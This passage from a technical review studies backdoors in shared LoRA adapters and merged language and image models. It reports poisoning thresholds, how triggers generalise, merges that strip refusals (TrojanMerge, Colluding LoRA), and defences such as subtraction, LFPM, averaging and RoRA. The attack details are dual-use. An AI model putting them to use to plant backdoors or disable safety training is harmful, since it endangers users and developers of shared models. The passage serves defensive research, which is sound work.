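Ten poisoned examples had no measurable effect on the smaller model, whose clean adapter already had an ASR of 1.7%. Twenty-five examples, or 4.4% of the enlarged training set, produced a fully reliable backdoor. Clean accuracy was 95.7% with or without these 25 examples. The larger model learned the backdoor from less data and was slightly more accurate on clean messages, so a more capable base model gave no protection here.

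In between, the result depended heavily on chance. With 22 poisoned examples, the ASR averaged 68.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Each run poisoned a different selection of prompt injections and started from different random weights, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the choice of examples.

The same 25 examples did not always work so well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the ASR averaged 70.6% over three runs, and one run reached only about 30%. With a longer trigger made of common words, the average for the smaller Qwen model was 79.4%. Reducing the LoRA's rank from 16 to 8 lowered the ASR to 52.8% without reducing accuracy on clean messages. However, an attacker who chooses the training data can also choose the rank, and Lelle did not test whether more poisoned examples would make up for the lower rank.

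Because so few poisoned examples are needed, the attacker need not be the adapter's developer. Someone who slipped a few dozen into a public dataset might plant a backdoor in an adapter that an honest developer trained on it. But the experiments covered only a simple task with two possible answers and a small training set, and the number needed may be different for an adapter trained on tens of thousands of conversations.

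### Inputs that resemble the trigger

A backdoor can respond to more than the exact phrase in its training data. For example, suppose every poisoned email in the hotel's training set begins with "see booking form 27". The adapter could learn to respond to the whole phrase, to any mention of a booking form, or to any email that starts with "see", because all three fit the poisoned examples equally well.

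Lelle tested 42 prefixes to see which would activate a backdoor whose trigger cited a numbered document from one series of technical standards. In a Qwen adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples, the trigger worked every time, and citations of other documents from that series worked 96% of the time. Removing the section number from the citation lowered the rate only to 90%. Citations of other bodies' standards in the same format worked 17% of the time, and random rare phrases 3%. The adapter had mainly learned the name of the series, and the structure of the citation mattered little.

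The backdoor generalized more broadly as the number of poisoned examples increased. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger activated the backdoor 53% of the time, and new citations from the same series did so 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the model first learns something close to the literal phrase and later learns a simpler feature.

Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, responded instead to how the prefix began. In the two runs where the backdoor worked well, prefixes that started with the same letters as the trigger's first word, a common preposition, had an average ASR of 84% and 90%, compared with 6% and 10% for other prefixes. Even a meaningless phrase activated the backdoor because its first word began with those letters. Capital letters mostly prevented this, which supports Lelle's explanation that Llama had learned to respond to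 one token, a unit of text that the model reads as a single symbol.

The longer trigger produced a third pattern in Qwen, in which versions with one word changed still activated the backdoor fairly often, but no prefix from the other categories did so more than 3% of the time. The range of prefixes that activate a backdoor therefore depends on both the trigger and the base model, and Lelle could not predict which feature a model would learn. A broad backdoor is easier to set off by accident and easier for a tester to find by chance, while a narrow one may not appear until the attacker uses it.

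### Other attacks on shared adapters

Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *The Philosopher's Stone*, had already attacked shared adapters in two ways. One uses a stronger language model to improve the poisoned training data, so that the adapter learns both the backdoor and better answers. The other merges a heavily poisoned module with an existing adapter. In a test with an agent (a language model that runs commands on a computer), the trigger made the agent download a harmless stand-in for malware with a success rate of up to 86%. Medical adapters recommended the attacker's chosen drug more than 92.5% of the time when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

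Liu and colleagues ran their own version of the merging attack for comparison. On Llama, it had lower accuracy (80.88%) and a lower attack success rate (89.53%) on the commonsense tests than the feed-forward-only merge. On Mistral, it preserved skills much better, scoring 56.77% on medical questions and 29.08% on coding. The best place to put a backdoor also seems to depend on the base model.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, start from a public adapter whose training data they do not have. Their method estimates which of the adapter's internal units matter most for its skill, and favours the clean version of those units when merging in a poisoned copy. Across four adapters, the attack success rate ranged from 67% to 82%. Task scores fell by no more than 1.5 points for two adapters and rose slightly for the other two.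 Simple additive merging weakened the backdoors in this study too, with success rates of only 21% to 64%.

The attack was easier to notice than those task scores suggest. Chen and colleagues also measured the false trigger rate, which is how often the planted behaviour appears without the explicit trigger. It was 6.8% for an adapter that detects unsafe text, compared with 4.7% for the clean version. For the other three adapters it was between 18% and 35%, compared with zero for the clean versions. Most of the competing attacks had higher rates, but a tester who tried similar inputs would still have a fair chance of seeing something wrong.

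*JailbreakLoRA* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2026) returns to training the skill and the backdoor together. Its method balances the training goals so that learning one does less damage to the others. Compared with earlier LoRA attacks, it improved the attack success rate by 16.0% and average performance on several tasks by 16.5%. Unlike a ready-made backdoor module, it needs a training run for each new adapter, so it suits an attacker who wants a few attractive adapters more than one who wants hundreds.

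### Evidence of real attacks

Researchers made the backdoored adapters in all these experiments, and there is little evidence about ones found outside research. Dong and colleagues told Hugging Face about their findings and, on its recommendation, looked through the projects reported on a vulnerability platform, where they found no Trojan adapters.

That check covered one platform at one time and could find only what someone had noticed and reported. A backdoor like Lelle's leaves accuracy unchanged, so its victims might see only an occasional misclassified message. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence of how many backdoored adapters are in circulation.

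## Unsafe behaviour that appears only in the combination

In the attacks described so far, a single module carried the backdoor, so a thorough enough test of that module could in principle have revealed it. But two modules that each behave safely when tested alone can still produce an unsafe model when combined.

### Why safe parts can have an unsafe sum

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a chat model stops refusing harmful requests once its weights have moved more than 1 unit in a certain direction. Modules 1 and 2 each move the weights 0.6 units in that direction. The model still refuses with either module attached on its own, so both pass a safety test. Their sum moves the weights 1.2 units, and the model stops refusing. Their average moves the weights only 0.6 units, so the model still refuses. If the user multiplies both modules by the same coefficient λ before adding them,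 the weights move 1.2λ units, and the model stops refusing when λ is above about 0.83.

The tests don't predict this because they show which side of the threshold a module is on, but not how close it is. A developer who could measure the movement directly might accept only modules below 0.5, which would make any sum of two safe, but a sum of ten would need a limit of 0.1. The developer would also have to know every direction that matters.

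Combining adapters can damage ordinary skills in a similar way. Aharon and colleagues merged four adapters that had passed their checks. The plain sum lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 62.8% to 44.5%. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.5 kept accuracy on GSM8K within one standard error of the base model's, and was among the best merges at preserving the HumanEval score.

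However, averaging safe modules does not always produce a safe model. Suppose a model stops refusing harmful requests when the product of its weights' movements in two directions exceeds 0.2. Module 1 moves the weights 1 unit in the first direction only, and module 2 moves them 1 unit in the second direction only. Either module alone gives a product of zero, but their average moves the weights 0.5 units in each direction, for a product of 0.25. Products like this occur in language models because attention multiplies queries by keys.

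Factor-wise addition also creates cross terms that neither module contains, such as the 0.25 in the top right cell of the earlier two-by-two example. If a change in that cell made the model unsafe, even a perfect measurement of each module alone would not reveal the problem.

### How many combinations there are

Testing every combination in advance quickly becomes impractical. The 796 public LoRAs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that the first section mentioned can form

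796 × 795 / 2 = 316,410 pairs

796 × 795 × 794 / 6 = 83,743,180 triples

At one minute per test, checking 796 adapters individually would take 13 hours, checking every pair 220 days, and checking every triple 159 years. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of adapters. Liu, Je and colleagues gathered 958 LoRAs for the same model, which is 20% more adapters but 45% more pairs (458,403 in total). Each pair might need several tests, because the result depends on the merging rule and the coefficients.

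*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes a similar problem in software engineering, where patches that work individually can cause unsafe behaviour together. It cites combinatorial interaction testing as a way to look for faults that only certain combinations of settings trigger. This method saves effort because one run of a program with ten options switched on covers 45 pairs of options. Merging ten adapters does not give the same saving. In the average of ten, the two modules from the first example would together move the weights only 0.12 units, so a safe result from testing the average would not show that their sum is safe.

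But most users don't need to test every combination. A website that wanted to certify all possible merges of the adapters it hosts would have to test each one, whereas a hotel that merges two adapters has only one merged model to test. That test would detect the movement of 1.2 units directly. The hotel would have to repeat it after changing an adapter, the merging rule or a coefficient. In the example, raising λ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the movement from 0.96, which is safe, to 1.08, which is unsafe.

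This reply is weaker for systems that combine adapters while they run. Kliukovkin describes one, DyMerge-LoRA, that fuses adapters on the spot when a request calls for several. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a method that also chooses the adapters automatically, merging the outputs of the 20 that seem most relevant to each input. There are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 20 adapters from 796. The paper reports little sign of destructive interference, but its benchmarks measured skills such as translation, and a model can keep those skills while no longer refusing harmful requests.

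An operator of such a system could keep the pool of adapters small enough to test every combination. Ten adapters have 1,013 combinations of two or more, which a computer could test in less than a day at one minute each. If the system also varied the weights from one input to the next, these tests would cover only some of the models it could produce.

### Lost refusals and triggered backdoors

Unlike a backdoor, a loss of refusals caused by combining modules needs no trigger, so anyone who makes a harmful request in plain words may get an answer. Two studies from 2026 caused this deliberately. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often altered chat models answered harmful requests before and after merging. Their attack, TrojanMerge, raised the rate to between 72% and 85% in the merged models. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) found the same kind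 of failure in several models, where LoRAs that seemed benign individually caused a broad loss of refusals when combined.

Backdoor triggers and a general loss of refusals call for different tests. Li and colleagues point out that triggers leave recognisable marks in the input, which some defences look for. Those defences don't help against a general loss of refusals, but testers can easily detect that loss in the merged model by making some harmful requests, without needing a secret phrase.

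A backdoor that needs both a particular combination of modules and a trigger would be harder to find than one that needs only one of them. The diluted email sorter in the earlier illustration would be an example if the other modules revived its backdoor. Testing the merged model without the trigger would reveal nothing wrong.

### Whether the altered models looked safe

Li and colleagues' measurements support their claim that the altered models were about as safe as the originals before merging, but only for some of the models. They altered two chat models from each of three families and made 520 harmful requests to each model. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. All figures in the table are percentages.

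| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, altered | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, chat model | 3.1 | 26.3 | 46.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama 2, Tulu 2 | 8.1 | 29.0 | 51.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 2, merged pair | 1.9 | 71.9 | 50.8 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3, chat model | 1.0 | 23.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3, Tulu 3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 65.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3, merged pair | 3.1 | 81.0 | 65.2 | 58.2 |
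| Mistral, chat model | 25.0 | 23.1 | 64.1 | 48.1 |
| Mistral, OpenChat 3.5 | 21.9 | 26.2 | 64.1 | 49.7 |
| Mistral, merged pair | 24.0 | 85.4 | 61.2 | 53.1 |

Three of the six altered models answered far more harmful requests than their originals. The Llama 2 chat model's rate rose from 3.1% (16 harmful answers) to 26.3% (137). The other three changed little on this test, but all six scored lower on MMLU. The two Mistral models dropped the most, by 16.0 and 14.4 points. Anyone who compared any of the six with its original on both tests would have seen a difference.

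That comparison requires the original, and an attacker who uploads a newly fine-tuned model does not have to publish a clean version of it. Without one, a model that gave 26% harmful answers would not look very suspicious, since an unaltered Mistral model gave 25%. These results also come from complete models, so they do not show whether the adapters in *Colluding LoRA* differed from clean ones in similar ways.

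The merged models became much more harmful as the coefficient λ rose. For Llama 3, the share of harmful answers was 20.0% at λ = 0.4 and about 81% at λ = 1. Li and colleagues place the sharpest, threshold-like change near λ = 0.6. In a separate test, they varied how much of the merge came from each model. For Mistral, 84.8% of answers were harmful when one model had 60% of the weight, and 46.9% when it had 90%. These weights sum to one, so the merges are weighted averages of the two models, yet they were much more harmful than either model alone.

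The choice of merging rule made less difference. Averaged over the three families, the share of harmful answers was between 73.6% and 79.4% for task arithmetic, DARE, TIES and KnOTS. These figures are close to the worst case, because Li and colleagues generally searched for the merge settings that gave the most harmful answers.

Li and colleagues also tried a defence that uses safety data to choose the weights. The defence gave almost all the weight to one of the two altered models. They count this as a failure because the user does not get a balanced merge. But the merged model is nearly the same as that one model, so it should be far less harmful than an even mixture. A user who saw the lopsided weights would also have a reason to examine both models.

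### Whether ordinary merging weakens safety

Merging can make a model less safe even without an attacker. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), cited in *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), found that naively merging specialised models into a safety-trained one made it less safe. However, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes merging methods that restore safety lost in fine-tuning.

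Merging the unaltered models in TrojanMerge's experiments did little harm. The merged Llama 2 model gave fewer harmful answers than either of its parts, and the merged Mistral model fell between its parts. The merged Llama 3 model gave slightly more than either part (3.1% compared with 1.0% and 1.9%), a difference of only a few answers. In each pair, both models had already learned to follow instructions, so these results provide little evidence about merging a chat model with one that has had no safety training.

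*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested that kind of merge by mixing each of two chat models with the base model it came from. As the base model's share increased, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, fell towards the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed (60% to 62% for Qwen). The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. Its measurements are broadly consistent with this for these two models, but mixing does not guarantee it, since TrojanMerge's merges were also mixtures and were more harmful than either of their parts.

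Ma and colleagues ran a larger experiment on adding skills. They made 120 merged models from three chat models, using two fine-tuned additions, four merging rules and five coefficients. One addition was a LoRA trained on mathematics, and the other was a public model with its refusals removed. They sent each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed.

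The mathematics LoRA did not weaken refusals in the two chat models that started with stronger ones. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 20% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 17%. Both rates fell after merging, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of the fall to scoring errors on copyright requests. Mistral-7B started at 48%, and both additions raised its rate, to between 51% and 65%. The four merging rules gave results within 3.5 percentage points of one another.

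Adding a harmless LoRA could also weaken refusals in a model that had stronger ones. A LoRA trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, raised Qwen's rate from 20% to 28%. A LoRA trained on programming raised it only to 24%, a difference small enough to be chance. Training on broad instructions may affect refusals more than training on a narrow skill, but one example of each is not enough to show a pattern.

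In these experiments, Ma and colleagues added one module at a time to a chat model. The results show that a module's safety depends on the model underneath it. A mathematics LoRA that passes safety tests on Llama could still make Mistral less safe. The results do not show that safe modules become unsafe together, because an operator who tested the module on that chat model would have seen the same loss of safety.

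Even a test of the exact merged model can miss a weakness if it uses only a fixed list of requests. Qwen with the mathematics LoRA at λ = 0.6 gave harmful answers to 10% of 50 sampled requests, and Llama with the same kind of addition did so for 6%. Ma and colleagues then searched automatically for text that would get past the refusals, which raised the rates to 28% and 12%. With publicly known jailbreak prompts, Qwen's merges gave harmful answers to 66% to 76% of requests, compared with 22% to 24% for Llama's.

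The merge did not necessarily cause these weaknesses. Among the six chat models that Ma and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma-2-9B with a mathematics LoRA had the lowest rate of harmful answers to plain requests, at 2%. The jailbreak prompts raised that rate to 60%, but Gemma's rate with those prompts was already 64% without the LoRA.

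## Subtracting a backdoor or diluting it with clean modules

A defender can use the same arithmetic to disable a backdoor, either by subtracting the backdoor from the merged model or by averaging the suspect module with others until the trigger stops working. Both methods are simple, but they can also remove the skill the user wanted.

### When the defender knows the backdoor vector

Subtracting the backdoor vector b from the backdoored model recovers the clean model exactly, because b is defined as the difference between the two. If a merge gave the poisoned module the coefficient λ, the defender subtracts λb. With LoRAs, both the merge and the subtraction have to act on the products BA, because factor-wise subtraction does not undo factor-wise addition. Subtraction is also inexact if the merge trimmed or compressed the weights, as TIES and SVD do, because the merged model then contains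 only an altered version of λb.

Computing b requires the clean model, and anyone who has that model can use it instead. Knowing b is more useful when many files contain the same backdoor. In the *LoRATK* attack, the attacker adds one backdoor module to many adapters that other people have shared. A defender who found one infected adapter and its public original could subtract the original to recover the backdoor module, then subtract that module from the attacker's other adapters. This would work only where the attacker had used the same module and coefficient. The method is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of the studies described here tested it.

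### Subtracting a stand-in for an unknown backdoor

Usually the defender does not know the trigger, or even whether there is a backdoor. For this case, Pawlak and colleagues propose Injection BV Subtraction, where BV stands for backdoor vector. The defender builds a harmless backdoor and subtracts it in place of the unknown one:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on clean images.
2. Fine-tune another copy on images in which a simple trigger, such as a white square, goes with a fixed wrong label.
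3. Subtract the first model from the second to get a backdoor vector v.
4. Subtract a multiple of v from the merged model: θ_new = θ_merged − μv.

The defender's dataset, label and trigger can differ from the attacker's, but the method works only if v also affects the model's response to the attacker's trigger. In the earlier illustration, the hotel's poisoned email sorter gave a complaint containing "marmalade" a score of +3 and misfiled it as an enquiry. Suppose the defender trains a backdoor on another word, and its vector also adds 2 to the score of emails that mention marmalade. Subtracting 1.6 times this vector lowers the complaint's score to −0.2, and the sorter files it correctly. But if the vector also adds 1 to the score of every ordinary email, the same subtraction lowers an enquiry's score from +1.2 to −0.4, and the sorter misfiles it as a complaint.

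To show that backdoors resemble each other, Pawlak and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between backdoor vectors on three image datasets.

| Backdoors compared | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both BadMerging | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Both BadNets | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The last row matters most, because the defender subtracts a simple *BadNets*-style backdoor to counter BadMerging. Even with a similarity of 0.67, subtracting the best multiple of v shortens the unknown vector b by only about a quarter, since √(1 − 0.67²) ≈ 0.74.

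Some of the similarity may also be an artefact. If both backdoor vectors come from subtracting the same clean model, that model's random variation is in both of them. Let n₀ be the random part of the clean model's weights, and n₁ and n₂ the random parts of the two backdoored models. If these are perpendicular and equally long, then even with no backdoor at all the cosine similarity is

(n₁ − n₀)·(n₂ − n₀) / (‖n₁ − n₀‖ ‖n₂ − n₀‖) = ‖n₀‖² / (2‖n₀‖²) = 0.5

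By that standard, the 0.67 for ImageNet100 suggests some shared structure and the 0.50 for CIFAR100 does not.

Pawlak and colleagues tested the defence on averages of ten CLIP image models for the same task, with a BadMerging backdoor in one of the ten. The table gives accuracy and ASR in per cent. The rows for 0.1 and 0.3 use the white square, but the pattern is not specified for the 0.5 results.

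| Coefficient μ | CIFAR100 accuracy | ASR | ImageNet100 accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 89.74 | 27.29 | 85.91 | 84.01 |
| 0.1 | 89.82 | 25.60 | 85.93 | 78.84 |
| 0.3 | 89.58 | 20.65 | 85.53 | 66.83 |
| 0.5 | 89.06 | 11.10 | 85.20 | 50.74 |

The defence weakened the attack and lowered accuracy by less than one point, but on ImageNet100 the trigger still worked half the time. It was less effective against stronger attacks. When the attacker combined three backdoor vectors into one, the defence reduced the ASR from 79.68% to 47.09% on CIFAR100, but only from 99.71% to 96.42% on ImageNet100. The defended results for four and five combined vectors are identical to the last digit, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Pawlak and colleagues call the method a simple baseline, not a final solution.

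Zhu and colleagues got much worse results when they merged models for six image tasks. After trying several coefficients, they subtracted the white-square vector at μ = 2.0. The next table shows the ASR on the attacked task and the average accuracy over all six tasks, in per cent. It also includes their defence, LFPM, which the next subsection explains.

| Attack and model | ASR, no defence | ASR, subtraction | ASR, LFPM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, subtraction | Accuracy, LFPM |
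|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, ViT-B/32 | 98.42 | 64.18 | 0.49 | 63.62 | 42.85 | 58.67 |
| LoBAM with LoRA, ViT-B/32 | 86.12 | 8.56 | 3.84 | 58.36 | 38.77 | 54.45 |
| BadMerging, ViT-L/14 | 85.01 | 90.26 | 0.89 | 64.98 | 58.68 | 61.93 |

Subtraction lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 20 points. Accuracy on satellite photographs fell from 62.16% to 22.53%. In the larger model, the attack success rate (ASR) went up. The higher coefficient probably explains much of the damage. The kind of merge may matter too. In an average of ten models for one task, nine clean models support the correct answer, whereas each skill in the six-task merge depends mainly on one model.

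### Training a counterweight in feature space

LFPM (linear feature path minimization), which Zhu and colleagues proposed in June 2026, adds a vector instead of subtracting one. It trains this vector to cancel the backdoor's effect on the model's features, the numbers from which the last layer computes its answer. The defender needs the merged model, the base model and some labelled images, in this case 10,000 from ImageNet, but not the trigger, the poisoned data or the separate modules.

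The merged model turns each image into a vector z of 512 features. The method first looks for 16 directions in this feature space that contribute little to correct classification. If P is the projection onto those directions, z is the sum of Pz, where a backdoor might act, and (I − P)z, which carries the ordinary content of the image.

The second step imitates a trigger by training a visual prompt, which is a small addition to the input. The prompt is trained to move the features of different images towards the same point within the 16 directions while changing the rest of the features as little as possible. Zhu and colleagues chose this goal because triggered inputs tend to have tightly clustered features.

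The method then fine-tunes a copy of the base model to classify images correctly in spite of the prompt, including the most harmful small variations of it. It computes the error from a mixture of two models' features,

(1 − α)g(x; θ_merged) + αg(x; θ_anti)

where g(x; θ) stands for the features of input x and θ_anti for the weights of the copy in training. Mixing features approximates mixing weights, as described earlier, so training can anticipate the final merge without building it at every step. Finally, the defender merges the weights themselves:

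θ_new = θ_pre + (1 − α)τ_merged + ατ_anti

In the table above, LFPM reduced the ASR to below 4% in every row and lowered average accuracy by between 3 and 5 points. Accuracy fell more on some skills. With BadMerging on the smaller model, for example, accuracy on satellite photographs fell from 62.16% to 45.66%. An attack designed with knowledge of LFPM had an ASR of 99.96% without a defence and 2.38% with LFPM.

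LFPM also works partly by dilution. Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.5 against BadMerging, which halves the backdoor's strength, and to 0.8 against the LoRA attack, which reduces it to a fifth. Halving it is not enough by itself. In a separate comparison, the ASR was 39.93% without the training steps that work on the mixture, compared with 1.13% for the full method. In the LoRA experiment, two older training methods that used the same prompts had slightly lower ASRs than LFPM (3.18% and 3.07%), so much of the benefit there seems to come from imitating the trigger.

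The theory does not fully cover the main result. Zhu and colleagues report that, after training, the features of the merged weights stayed close to the mixture of features only for α between roughly 0.6 and 1, but the BadMerging results use α = 0.5. LFPM took about 19 minutes of computing time, while building the vector for Injection BV Subtraction took 3.7 hours, though a defender could reuse that vector on other merges with the same base model.

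Another defence is Yang and colleagues' safety-aware subspace merging (2025). According to Pawlak and colleagues, it uses a mask to keep the merged weights in regions that are less susceptible to attack.

All the results for subtraction and LFPM come from image classifiers. LFPM's first step relies on images with class labels, and it is unclear what would replace them for a chatbot that writes free text.

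### Averaging a suspect model with others

Dilution has more support from work on language models. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, were the first to propose merging to clean a backdoored model. They average models for the same task, which dilutes the backdoor but keeps the skill the models share.

Arora and colleagues trained five backdoored versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each had a different kind of trigger, but all the triggers produced the label "negative". The table gives the ASR in per cent.

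| Kind of trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models averaged | All five and the clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
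| Words biased towards the label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Accuracy stayed at about 93% in every merge. Averaging all six models reduced the mean attack success rate over four datasets from 95% to 26%. The clean model's rate was 20%, so most of the remaining "successes" were ordinary mistakes that the altered text causes even without a backdoor.

Averaging is useful when a defender doesn't know which model is clean, since a defender who knew would use that model alone. The column for the five backdoored models shows that averaging can work even without a clean model, because each model is clean with respect to the other four triggers. This would not hold if several models contained the same backdoor. If an attacker had put one module into many shared adapters, three of the six models in a merge could contain it, and the backdoor would keep half its strength.

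The method also worked on LoRAs. On film reviews, the ASR of the rare-word backdoor fell from nearly 100% to 7.0% on Llama 2 7B and 5.0% on Mistral 7B. In another test, the backdoored language model produced malicious text when triggered, and averaging it with a clean model reduced the ASR from 98.5% to 2.0%. The merged model scored 53.0% on easy science questions, between the backdoored model's 45.3% and the clean model's 57.0%.

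How well averaging weakens a backdoor can depend on which clean models are used as well as how many. Arora and colleagues averaged the rare-word model with one clean model trained on reviews from another website. The ASR was still 99.5% when the clean model was trained on IMDB film reviews, and 78.0% when it was trained on Amazon reviews. Averaging with both of these and a third model trained on Yelp reduced the ASR to 13.1%, while accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.1%. The ASR also depended on training length. It was 67.3% after averaging when the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through the data and the clean one for three, much higher than for the other combinations of training lengths.

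Some backdoors, such as BadMerging, survive dilution. Dilution also weakens any skill the other models lack, so Arora and colleagues require models with the same architecture and the same kind of output. If a hotel averages its only email-sorting adapter with nine adapters for other tasks, the sorting skill shrinks to a tenth along with the backdoor.

Merging models for unrelated tasks can make a backdoor more effective. In the BadMerging experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the trigger's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 79.31% on the separate car-recognition model to 98.42% after merging. Average accuracy fell from 83.22% for the separate models to 63.62% for the merged model.

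### Vectors that attack when subtracted

Subtracting a task vector that contains an ordinary backdoor pushes triggered inputs away from the attacker's answer. In *BADTV*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that removes this protection. It puts two backdoors with separate triggers in one task vector, so that one works when a user adds the vector and the other when a user subtracts it. A user who subtracted a stranger's module to remove a behaviour, as in the toxicity experiments, could therefore install a backdoor.

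Hsu and colleagues tested several kinds of backdoor on five image datasets. The ASR was at least 82% for both addition and subtraction, except for one kind of backdoor on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. However, two of the subtraction results on MNIST with an ASR of 100% may not show a working backdoor. In both, accuracy after subtraction was exactly 11.35%, the share of ones among the test images. A model that answered "one" to every picture would have that accuracy, and if "one" was the attacker's target, its ASR would be 100% even without a trigger. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the models gave the target answer on pictures without the trigger.

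Further training on clean data did little to remove the backdoor from a merged model, leaving the attack success rate (ASR) between 92% and 96%. Diluting the backdoor by merging in clean tasks was more effective. With three clean tasks, an attack using a small fixed pattern had an ASR of 13.99%, although a stronger trigger raised this to 49.8%. With seven, the ASR fell substantially in most settings. Hsu and colleagues also report high ASRs on five language models, and say two defences designed for task arithmetic failed mainly because they reduced accuracy on clean inputs too much.

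### When subtraction spares the skill

The hotel example gives a simple condition for a useful stand-in vector. Suppose that v adds g to the score of emails with the trigger and c to the score of ordinary emails. The defender has to lower the triggered complaint's score by more than 3, and can afford to lower the enquiry's by less than 1.2. A coefficient μ that does both has to satisfy

3/g < μ < 1.2/c

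With g = 2 and c = 1, μ would have to be above 1.5 and below 1.2, so no coefficient works. If c were 0.5, any coefficient between 1.5 and 2.4 would work.

The defender can widen this range in three ways. Training the clean and backdoored copies from the same starting values on the same examples in the same order removes ordinary variation from v and should make c smaller. Using a trigger closer to the attacker's should make g larger. Merging in clean modules for the same task weakens the backdoor, so the defender has to subtract less. None of these methods helps if v comes from a different base model.

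Choosing μ is still a problem. The defender can find the upper limit by testing ordinary emails, but measuring the lower limit requires emails that contain the trigger. Zhu and colleagues could measure both because they had planted the backdoor. A defender who does not know the trigger can only subtract as much as possible without harming the skill too much, and tests on ordinary emails will not show whether that was enough to remove the backdoor.

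## Editing a suspect adapter

Subtraction requires a vector from a second model. A defender who has only the suspect adapter and its base model can instead try to train the backdoor away with clean examples, edit the adapter's weights, or correct the model's activations as it runs. Training on clean examples is the simplest of these methods, but it often fails.

### Why clean training leaves a backdoor in place

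Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied backdoors in the base model. They poisoned three language models, then trained each on clean examples of a similar task, using either a LoRA or their own variant, RoRA. The table gives the ASR in per cent after clean training, for a backdoor triggered by a rare word. SST-2 is the film-review task, and CoLA is the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA come from an earlier paper.

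| Model | SST-2: full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA | CoLA: full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.63 | 99.70 | 7.48 | 99.62 | 100.0 | 4.85 |
| RoBERTa | 13.75 | 99.74 | 6.49 | 99.86 | 100.0 | 5.69 |
| LLaMA | 33.66 | 100.0 | 2.31 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.24 |

LoRA left the backdoor almost untouched. Full fine-tuning overwrites the poisoned weights directly and did better on film reviews, but it failed on CoLA.

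Luong and Chen argue that training a LoRA on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor because the update is too weak and points in unhelpful directions. Other researchers had blamed LoRA's low rank. The update is weak partly because the poisoned model can already do much of the task. Before any clean training, their BERT model classified 86% of customer reviews correctly, so the LoRA had little left to learn.

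They work out how strong the update must be in a simple linear classifier. Let σ_pre be the largest singular value of the base weights, which is the most they can stretch an input, and σ_Δ the same quantity for the LoRA. On a triggered input, the backdoor favours the attacker's label by up to ρ_bd σ_pre. The LoRA, multiplied by s, favours the correct label by at least s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_Δ. Here ρ_cl measures the LoRA's support for the correct label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr how much of that support the trigger can take away. If ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr, the correct label wins when

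s > ρ_bd σ_pre / ((ρ_cl − ρ_tr) σ_Δ)

With invented values of σ_pre = 10, σ_Δ = 0.5, ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_cl = 0.4 and ρ_tr = 0.2, the LoRA would need multiplying by more than 50. If better training raised ρ_cl to 0.6 and lowered ρ_tr to 0.1, a factor of 20 would be enough. (The paper's stated assumption makes ρ_bd a lower limit on the backdoor's push, while the proof needs an upper one. Setting ρ_bd to 1 repairs the result, since no push can exceed σ_pre.)

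Scaling up an ordinary LoRA after training had the predicted effect on LLaMA. The ASR stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply, but very large factors also lowered accuracy on clean inputs. RoRA therefore changes the training as well:

- It randomly drops part of the base model's contribution, so the LoRA has to learn more of the task itself.
- It penalises overlap between the LoRA and the main directions of the base weights, where the backdoor may lie.
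- After training, it enlarges the LoRA in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the base weights.

Most of the benefit came from the random dropping. When the trigger was a whole sentence, dropping alone reduced LLaMA's ASR on film reviews from 100% to 12.76%, the penalty alone left it at 98.35%, and the full method reduced it to 11.88%. RoRA was less reliable on CoLA, where the sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa. RoRA also needs tuning, since halving the dropping rate for LLaMA raised the ASR for the rare-word trigger to 54.13%, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger would not see the difference. Luong and Chen report the best of several runs, so a typical run may do worse.

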